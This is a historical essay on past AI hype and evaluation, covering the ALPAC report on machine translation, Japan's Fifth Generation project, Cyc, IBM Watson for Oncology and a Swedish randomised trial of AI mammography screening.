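Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his time, and his more careful statement, that the goal was out of reach for "the foreseeable future", held for decades. But like Dreyfus a few years later, he overstated how permanent a real obstacle was, in his case by extending his claim to all imaginable programs. Today's language models acquire a great deal of knowledge about the world from text, and they easily handle the example of Little John's toy box.

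### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the three main sponsors of the research, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, paid for an independent review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) carried it out, and the National Academy of Sciences published the findings as *Language and Machines* (1966). John Pierce of Bell Labs, the sceptic from the 1961 panel at MIT, chaired the committee. The other members who served to the end were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation.

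Hays and Oettinger knew machine translation far better than Lighthill would know AI, but they weren't neutral. Hutchins (1996) says in *ALPAC* that both had become disillusioned with the field's progress. Oettinger (1963) had already broadly endorsed Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed the dream of perfect translation on "overzealous propagandists" and wishful users.

The best evidence on quality came from an experiment Carroll designed. He took four passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, picked 36 sentences at random from each, and collected three human and three machine translations of them. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the sentences for clarity on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable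 study". A second group, who could read Russian, ranked the translations in much the same way. The raters didn't know which translations came from machines, so Oettinger's and Hays's doubts can't explain the gap.

In another study, readers of unedited machine translations in physics worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

Machine translation was also slow when it included human correction. The US Air Force ran the largest operation, and its computer translated about 7,500 Russian words an hour. But documents waited in queues for editing, typing and the insertion of figures, so the average translation took 109 days. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used freelance translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

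Machine translation was not cheap either. The Air Force spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation, not counting overhead or the computer. Its own translators cost $40, outside contractors $33, and the freelance service the equivalent of $21.60.

Unedited output cost only $7.63, but it wasted readers' time. The committee valued an analyst's time at $10 an hour and estimated that each reader would lose 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, or 80 cents. With *N* readers, the saving over the freelance service in dollars was therefore:

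21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80*N*

The saving disappears at 18 readers. One agency sent 175 copies of most of its translations, which would mean a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words. This calculation assumes that everyone who received a copy read it, which may not be true, since the committee worried elsewhere in the report about translations that nobody read.

The committee also doubted that the government needed the technology. About 500 translators were registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, less than the roughly $20 million it had spent over ten years on research into machine translation and related subjects.

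The report concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right, and funding practical aids for human translators. The German military's translators, for example, took 66% longer on average without a computer-made glossary of a text's technical terms. The committee did not say machine translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that machine translation would one day be practical, though he thought it "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge they needed.

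Most American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins writes that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in Science, found only a few American institutions still working on it. But the report didn't cause the whole decline. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before it came out, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Work at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

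### Objections to the report

Hutchins mainly objects to the committee's comparison of old and new translations. The committee printed recent output from four systems, one of which turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets" while another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". It then printed sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM system and remarked that they were more readable. This was unfair, because the 1954 system could handle only sentences like the ones its makers had prepared for it, while the later systems, two of them still experimental, were translating an ordinary article about space biology. The comparison shows how little the 1954 sentences had revealed about ordinary text, but it can't show that the field had gone backwards or stood still. The case against the machines of 1964 rested instead on Carroll's comparison with human translators.

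Hutchins also objects that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian. It ignored businesses, other languages, and countries where scientists couldn't rely on most research appearing in English. I think this is the more serious problem, because people took a narrow finding as a verdict on the whole technology. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and the United States fell behind.

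He also disputes the $20 million figure, which included the cost of the committee itself, linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and probably a lot of computer equipment. He estimates that American research actually cost nearer $12 million or $13 million, which was still a great deal for such poor results.

### What newspaper readers lacked

The committee used text that nobody had chosen to suit the machine. In Carroll's experiment, some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so anyone free to pick the examples could have shown only machine translations that looked as good as a person's. Any demonstration on chosen material has this problem, including the staged videos of driverless cars that came decades later. A reporter in 1954 could have exposed it by asking to supply a sentence.

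The committee could also compare the machine with human translators, and it knew what each cost. Reporters in 1954 marvelled that the computer produced two and a half lines a second. They could not have known that correcting later systems' output would take months, or that a freelance translator would do the job better for less money.

Useful machine translation did arrive, but decades later than Dostert forecast. It came from systems that learn from vast amounts of text instead of following handwritten rules. People now routinely read machine translations that no human has edited.

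## The Fifth Generation project and Cyc, 1981 to 2023

The ALPAC committee could judge machine translation because it had translations to test and prices to compare. Two later projects differed greatly in how much evidence they gave outsiders. Japan's Fifth Generation project had public money, stated aims and an end date, and people openly debated its worth when it closed. Cyc, an American attempt to write down common sense by hand, began partly in response to the Japanese project. It ran for about forty years without producing a result that clearly counted as success or failure.

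### Japan's ten-year plan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and the following year opened an institute, ICOT, to run it. The plan was to build computers around logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. This takes a lot of computation, so ICOT also designed machines in which many processors worked on a problem at once. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and says the project employed around 100 young engineers.

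Ehud Shapiro, a logic programming researcher, recorded the project's goals in 1982 and assessed the results ten years later. One goal was to build an integrated system of hardware and software suited to the main computer applications of the next decade, which the Japanese expected to involve "knowledge information processing". Another was to gain national prestige by doing original research and sharing it with the world, in answer to the accusation that Japan relied on imported ideas.

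In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) concluded that the project had fully achieved both goals. ICOT had built a complete operating system, PIMOS, in its own logic programming language, and MITI had agreed to give the software away. But Shapiro and other supporters had also hoped that within ten years logic programming would be proven superior "beyond doubt" and commercial products would be close to market, and neither had happened. In his view, ICOT had shown that the approach was practical, but not that it was better. He thought part of the trouble was that ICOT's researchers had invented applications themselves instead of working with people who needed them.

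Whether the project succeeded therefore depends on which aims one uses. The written goals were loose enough that a sympathetic judge could say the project met them. Building machines that were better than ordinary computers was a much harder standard, and it was the one that mattered to foreign governments and companies worried about losing the computer market.

The evaluators were mostly sympathetic. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and programs, and for its large gains from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, valued the plan itself above the results that followed over the next ten years, because of the way Japan had gathered expert opinion and built a consensus.

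Some of the evaluators also had ties to the project. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) disclosed that he had spent a year at ICOT on a grant and had an "insider's view". At the closing workshop, one speaker after another urged the two MITI officials present to extend ICOT's life, which Shapiro compared to psychological warfare by the "Logic Programming Mafia". This makes the speakers' criticisms more informative than their praise. Most thought the hardware mattered less than the software in the long run, and some called the hardware spending a mistake. They also seemed to agree that the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's own machines.

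The New York Times was harsher, running the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation" on 5 June 1992. The economist Thayer Watkins, drawing on that article, reports that defenders of the project said it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. That is a real benefit, but a government could have provided the training without promising a new generation of computers.

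Newspaper readers in 1992 didn't need to understand logic programming to see that the Fifth Generation project's ten years were up and that logic machines had not taken over the industry.

### Expert systems and the 1984 panel

Fear of the Japanese project helped bring money into American AI during the 1980s. Much of it went to expert systems, programs that do a narrow job by applying rules collected from human specialists. The best-known success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation. R1 worked out which components a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. Historians credit it with saving the company about $40 million a year.

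One such success did not mean companies could buy an expert system for any subject. These systems were brittle, which means they failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. Lenat's favourite example was a medical program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles if the user reported reddish spots.

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 conference panel on the gap between expectations and results in AI. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, described a worst case in which, five years later, the American military's autonomous vehicles did not drive, the Fifth Generation project had failed, every start-up had collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter". He did not think this or a milder version was very likely, but he wanted the field to discipline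 itself and educate the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried most about large companies. Oil companies and computer makers were setting up AI groups with people who had barely worked in the field. He expected that when those groups disappointed their employers, the company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, who could cut the research budget. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had told a doubtful colleague he could deliver what he was promising within ten years, and that he hadn't.

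John McDermott replied that disappointed customers would simply become better informed, because some systems really were useful. Ron Ohlander, from the Pentagon's research agency, expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but enough successes to keep government money coming. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" and rejected a comparison with machine translation, which he thought had rested on too few ideas. But he also criticised colleagues who saw a small system work and assumed that 30,000 rules or a faster machine would solve the remaining problems, a mistake close to Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy.

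An audience member then asked which expert systems from the previous five years were successfully in use, apart from R1, and said, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several, including four or five more at Digital. For the systems outside Digital, he could not say how widely they were used or how much money they saved. Someone who didn't know how expert systems worked could have asked this question, and McDermott's answer suggested that the boom went well beyond what the evidence supported.

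By the end of the 1980s much of the boom was over, and several makers of specialised AI computers had failed. The worst case did not fully come true, since Japan finished its project roughly on schedule and then started another, called Real World Computing. But the panel had publicly identified the main danger while investment was still rising. An investor would have learned more from the transcript than from R1's savings alone.

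### How Cyc was supposed to work

Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that people use when specialized rules don't cover a case. In the 1970s he had written a program called AM that explored mathematics and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, helped him win a national war-game tournament two years running. Both programs eventually stopped finding anything interesting, and he concluded that a computer needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much more.

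A group of American companies gave him the chance to test this idea. They had founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 because they feared Japanese competition, according to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). Cyc began there in 1984 and passed to a separate company, Cycorp, about ten years later.

Cyc consisted of a store of statements, called assertions, and an inference engine, the software that drew conclusions from them. The staff wrote the assertions in a formal language based on logic. They tried to supply what writers leave out because every reader knows it. Stanford Magazine gives the example of a reader who learns that George Bush is in Washington and assumes that his foot is there too. A computer needs a rule for this, which might be written as:

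If *x* is in place *p*, and *y* is a body part of *x*, then *y* is in *p*.

If Cyc contains the facts that Bush is in Washington and that his foot is part of his body, the inference engine can substitute Bush for *x*, the foot for *y* and Washington for *p*, and conclude that the foot is in Washington. The rule would be wrong about an amputated foot, so Cyc treated many rules as true only by default and allowed more specific information to override them. It also sorted assertions into contexts called microtheories, so "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" could both be in the system without contradiction.

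Cyc was hard to build because people had to think of so many rules. An early version concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts but no rule that a statue must keep its shape.

Lenat compared this manual work to priming a pump and expected it to become unnecessary. Once Cyc knew enough, he thought, it would understand ordinary text, learn by reading, and finally run its own experiments to discover things people didn't know. The project's claim to be on a path to its goal depended on this change from hand entry to learning, and no one could tell from the number of assertions how close the change was.

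### Forty years of forecasts

In 1985 Lenat planned to encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, which he estimated would take roughly 150 person-years. In a 1994 interview, WIRED's *CYC-O* asked why his estimate of the number of rules needed for common sense had risen from one million to two million and then four million. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," he replied, adding that Cyc would need another 20 to 40 million items over the next decade.

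The published record of what Cycorp delivered is less complete. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about a million hand-written rules after 100 person-years of work. Stanford Magazine gives figures for 2002, and *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the final totals from a history of the project. The table combines these figures with forecasts from Lenat's other progress reports and interviews.

| Date of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
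|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | By 1990 the team had turned from the articles to the unstated knowledge behind them |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to learn mainly by reading | In 1995 people were still writing the rules by hand |
| 1994 | 20 to 40 million more items within a decade | 1.5 million assertions in all by 2002, after 600 person-years and $60 million |
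| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | About 30 million by the early 2020s, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million |

Even these numbers are hard to interpret. Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, reported that Cyc had about 400,000 "significant" assertions in September 1995, two months before Lenat published his figure of a million. Both figures may be right if they were counted differently. A single general rule, that two biological groups don't overlap unless one contains the other, can replace millions of statements such as "no mouse is a moose". So a system with more assertions doesn't necessarily know more, and a smaller count can be a sign of better design.

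The cost per assertion looks more encouraging, falling from about $40 for those added up to 2002 to about $5 for those added afterwards. Lenat's supporters could take the drop as a sign that the knowledge already in Cyc was making it easier to add more. But later work for clients probably included many business rules that the customer had already written down, which are much easier to encode than the unstated assumptions of daily life.

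In 2016 Lenat declared that Cyc's general knowledge was essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described plans for a personal assistant and for work with banks. By Lenat's original standard, Cyc should already have been learning from ordinary text with little help. Yet according to a paper he wrote with Gary Marcus in 2023, people still checked each new rule by hand before adding it.

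### What outsiders could find out

Outsiders curious about Cyc met obstacles from early on. Goetz and Sandvik (1994) discussed the terms of access on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Cyc was free, but users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have good enough security. Phil Goetz had asked MCC for the forms seven months earlier, and they never came. Whitten's guide, which he compiled with other internet users, reported that some of the team thought asking when Cyc would be completed was like asking when a person would be finished. The team preferred to ask when Cyc would be useful, and believed it already was.

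In 1994, Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, had a rare chance to see Cyc for himself. He prepared a list of questions and visited for a demonstration. Stoffer (2000) quotes some of them in *CYC*. One was how much taller Tom is than Harry, given that Tom is three inches taller than Dick and Dick is two inches taller than Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself.

Pratt never got to ask the questions because, as Finney (2001) explains in *Re*, a mailing-list post summarising Pratt's report, they were obviously far beyond what anyone could expect of the system. Cyc contained the facts that bread is food and that the Earth has an atmosphere, but not that bread isn't a drink or that the sky is blue. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It also had the facts that people without food get hungry and can die of starvation, but nothing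 connecting hunger with starvation. Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc didn't know you die without food, which is a little harsher than Finney's account.

This was one short session with an early version, and a list of gaps will make any system look foolish. But Pratt had chosen what to look for, so his visit revealed things that a prepared demonstration would not. Finney got the impression that Cyc's knowledge of a subject depended mostly on whether somebody had entered that particular fact, which was bad news for a project meant to get beyond entering facts one by one. Finney found no sign that the team had invited Pratt or anyone else back to see improvements.

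Cyc's best result came in a 1998 Pentagon competition. Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, reported that Cyc and about a dozen other teams had to encode 300 pages of difficult material and then answer questions about it. Cyc scored more than all the others combined, "according to the company". Finney pointed out that Cyc's staff had practised encoding documents for years, so a win was evidence that Cyc was a strong tool in expert hands, but not much evidence that it had common sense. The economist Robin Hanson took the result as strong evidence that Cyc was ahead of its competitors, provided the contest was fair. Both judgments can be right, because Cyc could have been the best system of its kind and still been far from able to read on its own.

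Cycorp released a small public version of Cyc, called OpenCyc. Stanford Magazine expected it to give the public a first chance to judge the project, but the planned version had only about 60,000 of Cyc's 1.5 million assertions. If it had performed poorly, that would have shown little about the full system. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people had confused it with Cyc itself.

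Paying customers were another possible source of evidence. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic all used Cyc, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The clinic wanted to find patients for studies, and its doctors could enter requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were in the system before the project began. If correct, the figure is good evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful, but nobody outside the company could check it.

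Most other work was even less visible. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertised tens of millions of rules and mentioned seven large corporate customers without naming them. Customers who keep paying presumably get something of value, but they may have been buying a well-made expert system, and an outsider could not confirm that Cyc was more than that.

Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis, who were both sympathetic to Lenat's general approach, wrote in 2015 that it was "very difficult for an outsider to determine what has been accomplished". They knew of no published, systematic evaluation, which made Cyc nearly impossible to refute. Lenat's dates passed, but they came with no agreed test, so he could always say that Cyc needed more preparatory work. The Fifth Generation spent about twice as much money and was called a failure within a decade, partly because it had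 announced when its results could be judged. Anyone who compared the two projects by their reputations in 1992 would have favoured Cyc for being harder to examine. The same bias can favour present-day AGI companies that publish little.

### The case for patience

Lenat's defenders had reasonable arguments. Entering common sense by hand was bound to take decades if it worked at all, and an early test could have ended the project before Cyc had enough knowledge to show any benefit. Lenat wrote in 1995 that his team had known from the start that success was unlikely. Nils Nilsson told Stanford Magazine that he knew of nobody else trying to capture all of common sense, so cancelling Cyc would have meant giving up on the approach. Cyc also produced useful ideas. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, says that its techniques for handling context and reasoning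 at scale have affected most people's lives.

Others admired the attempt itself. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to get symbolic AI to work, meaning AI that reasons with explicit statements. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it.

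Hanson went further in an exchange on Overcoming Bias, where he found Lenat's theory "quite plausible" and asked the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, to explain what was wrong with it. Hanson had also suggested in 2001 that if Pratt wanted better measures of progress, he should create them himself. That seems unfair, since Pratt had brought questions and Cyc wasn't ready for them. Patience is a good reason to keep funding a long experiment, but not to skip measuring its progress. Cycorp could have published the same few hundred everyday questions and Cyc's answers every year without giving away its software. Low scores in 1990 wouldn't have been embarrassing if they had risen steadily afterwards.

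Critics such as Pratt thought Lenat's premise was wrong and that computers needed better reasoning more than they needed more facts. Lenat dismissed the search for a simple theory of thought as "physics envy" and insisted that, until somebody found one, his approach was the only way to give a computer common sense. Language models, which learn from text, eventually refuted that claim. In their 2023 paper, published shortly before Lenat died, he and Marcus acknowledged that chatbots often understood ordinary English better than Cyc did. They proposed combining the two so that Cyc could check the chatbots' reasoning.

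## IBM Watson in cancer care, 2011 to 2022

Unlike Cyc, IBM's Watson faced a public test that it could clearly pass or fail. In February 2011 this question-answering system easily beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, in a televised match on the show. IBM then used Watson's fame to sell hospitals software that recommended cancer treatments, but never gave that software an equally good test.

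### What the quiz show tested

The match was close to a held-out test, because an outside party picked the clues from unaired games that the show's writers had prepared for human players. IBM therefore could not fit Watson to them. Watson had no internet connection. It could buzz in faster than a person, which was a real advantage, but it still needed the right answers.

Watson first identified the type of answer a clue required, such as a person or a city. It then searched a large store of encyclopedias, news reports and other texts for candidate answers, often finding a hundred or more. Scoring programs rated the evidence for each candidate, for example by checking whether the dates fitted or how closely a passage matched the clue. A statistical model combined the scores into a probability that the candidate was right, and Watson buzzed only if the top candidate's probability was high enough.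 IBM had set the model's weights using thousands of old clues with known answers.

Cancer treatment has no supply of known answers like the one Jeopardy! provided. Two good oncologists may choose different treatments for the same patient, especially after a first treatment has failed. It can take years to learn how the patient does, and even then nobody knows how the patient would have done on the other treatment. On Jeopardy!, Watson could also skip a clue when its confidence in an answer was low, whereas doctors most want help when the answer is uncertain. The Jeopardy! win was good evidence that Watson could find facts in text, which is only a small part of an oncologist's job.

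### The MD Anderson project

In October 2013 MD Anderson, the University of Texas's cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". Its joint press release with IBM (MD Anderson, 2013) described a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would start with leukaemia. The partners expected it to help doctors plan treatment and notice harmful side effects, match patients to clinical trials, and help researchers make discoveries. The release cited the Jeopardy! win and a 240% improvement in "system performance" since then, but didn't specify what this measured, so the figure could have reflected faster answers to quiz questions rather than any improvement at medical tasks.

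The project had begun in 2012 and spent $62.1 million without putting a system into use, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* (2017). Nobody had updated the software for the hospital's new patient records, so it couldn't work with current data. Best Practice AI, quoting Forbes, reports that the project moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and that planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place.

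University auditors found that MD Anderson had skirted purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). A news report carried by MacSurfer says the hospital awarded most of the contracts without competition and that about $39 million went to IBM. But the University of Texas System lists the audit as a procurement review, so the findings were weak evidence on whether Watson could have done the job. IBM continued to defend the product.

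Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave a more useful account of the technical problems to the health news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which are full of abbreviations, errors and personal styles of writing. The larger obstacle was a shortage of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients, she said, were too few to show which subgroups respond to which treatment. Chin had reason to blame the technology, since the auditors had criticised her management, but both problems would have affected any team.

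Outsiders learned about the failure partly because MD Anderson belongs to a public university with its own auditors. A private hospital could have ended the same project without telling the public.

### How Watson learned to recommend treatments

IBM told STAT that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology, the product it was selling to other hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, had agreed in 2012 to train that system. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, and Watson products cost $200 to $1,000 per patient.

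A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details and pressed a button marked "Ask Watson". The software then listed possible treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It also searched the medical literature and attached relevant articles. According to Scientific American, the recommendations came from the training by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, not from the articles. Watson for Oncology was passing on the judgement of a few specialists, much like the expert systems of the 1980s.

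STAT's reporters watched three of those specialists discuss bladder cancer with five IBM engineers, including what Watson should recommend when the cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence, and one wondered aloud whether a treatment could be rated green without any. They still had to choose a colour, and a user in another country would see it without knowing about their doubts.

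Some buyers misunderstood what they had bought. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of chest cancer care said his team told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". Despite his expertise in cancer, he was an outsider when it came to judging Watson.

IBM was more critical of Watson internally than in public. In the summer of 2017 Andrew Norden, then the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, presented slides to colleagues that STAT later obtained. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the training cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors and engineers had made up the patients. There were 635 such cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and one or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. Yet in 2018 an IBM senior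 vice president still said that Watson had ingested all of the hospital's data on past patients and their results.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the developers had started with real patients' records, and that IBM then decided invented cases would work better because old records reflect outdated treatments. That is a reasonable argument for using invented cases to teach a system current practice, but it doesn't excuse telling customers something else. Using invented cases also meant that Watson could not learn from patients' outcomes which treatments worked. Real records alone wouldn't have solved that problem, because Watson was trained to copy doctors' choices regardless of what happened to the patients.

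In the most alarming example in the slides, Watson recommended a drug combination that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case, and the documents mention no harm to real patients. The slides report "multiple examples" of unsafe advice, but STAT's article doesn't give the total number of cases, so readers can't work out how often Watson made such mistakes or whether doctors make fewer.

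### What agreement with doctors measures

The published evidence for Watson for Oncology consisted mostly of concordance studies, which count how often its advice agrees with the treatment that a hospital's doctors choose. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine of them from China, India and South Korea, none of them randomised. They reported about 82% agreement across eight of the studies, counting a match if Watson had classed the doctors' choice as either recommended or for consideration. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown:

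| Watson's rating of the doctors' choice | Share of 1,738 patients |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 55% |
| For consideration | 29% |
| Not recommended | 10% |
| Not covered by Watson | 6% |

The second row shows how much the agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. A system can raise its rate by listing more options for consideration, and one that listed every treatment would agree with every doctor without being useful.

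Even a strict agreement rate can't show whether the advice is good. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, the doctors choose it for 80 of them, and Watson agrees with the doctors on 90. Watson is right for only 70 patients if all ten disagreements are about patients the doctors got right, but for 90 if they are all about patients the doctors got wrong and Watson finds the best treatment each time. So Watson could be clearly worse or clearly better than the doctors with the same 90% agreement rate. With 100% agreement, patients would get the same treatment they would have had without Watson.

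In Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options*, Norden acknowledged that an Indian study of 638 breast cancer cases was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right. He still thought the 90% agreement between them showed that the system was useful. He also co-authored the published version of the study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018).

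A system that agrees with experts would be valuable in hospitals that have none. A hospital in Mongolia's capital that employed no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions almost every time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. If the alternative was a generalist with little cancer training, copying New York's specialists may well have helped. But those patients had no specialist to catch a bad recommendation, and the treatments chosen in New York may not suit other countries. In South Korea, for example, national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

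Some researchers tried to do more than count how often Watson agreed with doctors. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, had an expert panel compare Watson's options with what doctors had done, which at least allows for the possibility that the doctors were wrong. IBM employees co-wrote the paper. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, examined retrospectively how agreement related to prognosis in gastric cancer patients. Prognosis is closer to what patients care about, but a frail patient may be unable to take the standard treatment and may also die sooner. Watson could then appear to help patients merely because it agreed with doctors more often about the healthier ones.

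An unpublished result from a Copenhagen hospital may have been the most useful concordance figure for a buyer. Doctors there agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and complained that it relied too heavily on American studies, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The hospital couldn't tell from the figure whether Watson or its doctors were right, but it could tell that its doctors would reject most of the advice. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) recommends the same kind of check, in which sellers prove their product on a hospital's own data before the hospital commits to it.

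### IBM's replies and the sale

In 2017, IBM said publicly that Watson saved doctors time and was improving quickly, and that the company had presented data at meetings and in peer-reviewed journals. Norden told STAT that a clinical trial was no more necessary than a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because jumping without a parachute is known to be deadly, whereas cancer patients without Watson still had doctors.

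In his slides from that June, he gave a different reason for avoiding a trial. He warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business. He also described the existing concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Outsiders could not read these assessments until someone leaked them, but they could have noticed that IBM had no completed trial to show.

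After the leak, IBM said it had issued 11 software releases in the past year and added national treatment guidelines. In a reply quoted in Fortune (Morris, 2018), the company called the report neither accurate nor "timely". The slides were a year old, so the complaint about timing had some merit. But the number of releases shows only that IBM was still working on the product.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies didn't disclose the price. IBM had paid $2.6 billion in 2016 for just one of the firms it bought to build the division. The sale was a commercial retreat, but it doesn't show whether Watson was medically useful, since companies also sell products that work.

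### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden ran a much better test of a different kind of medical AI, software meant to help radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every examination. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results in The Lancet in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

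The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so the main worry was that they would miss more cancers.

The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed, but the apparent 12% reduction could easily be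 due to chance.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. This percentage, called sensitivity, is:

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from these 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill. The panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die when AI is used.

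False alarms did not increase. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got one.

The result applies to one version of the software in one country's screening programme, and reading a mammogram is a narrower task than choosing a treatment. It's also easier to test, because most missed cancers show up within about two years. IBM would have needed longer to measure survival, but it could have randomly assigned patients to have their cases discussed with or without Watson, then compared costs and how often doctors followed treatment guidelines. In his slides, Norden listed both among the things demanding customers would want to see, and predicted that Watson was unlikely to improve either.

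A hospital manager who knows nothing about neural networks can use the Swedish figures to estimate how many more cancers the software would find and how much reading it would save radiologists. Random assignment makes it unlikely that healthier women or better radiologists explain the difference. The researchers also registered the trial publicly and paid for it with government and charity money, so a bad result would have been hard to hide. Watson's buyers paid up to $1,000 per patient without knowing whether it would help any patient.

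## Driverless cars, 2015 to 2026

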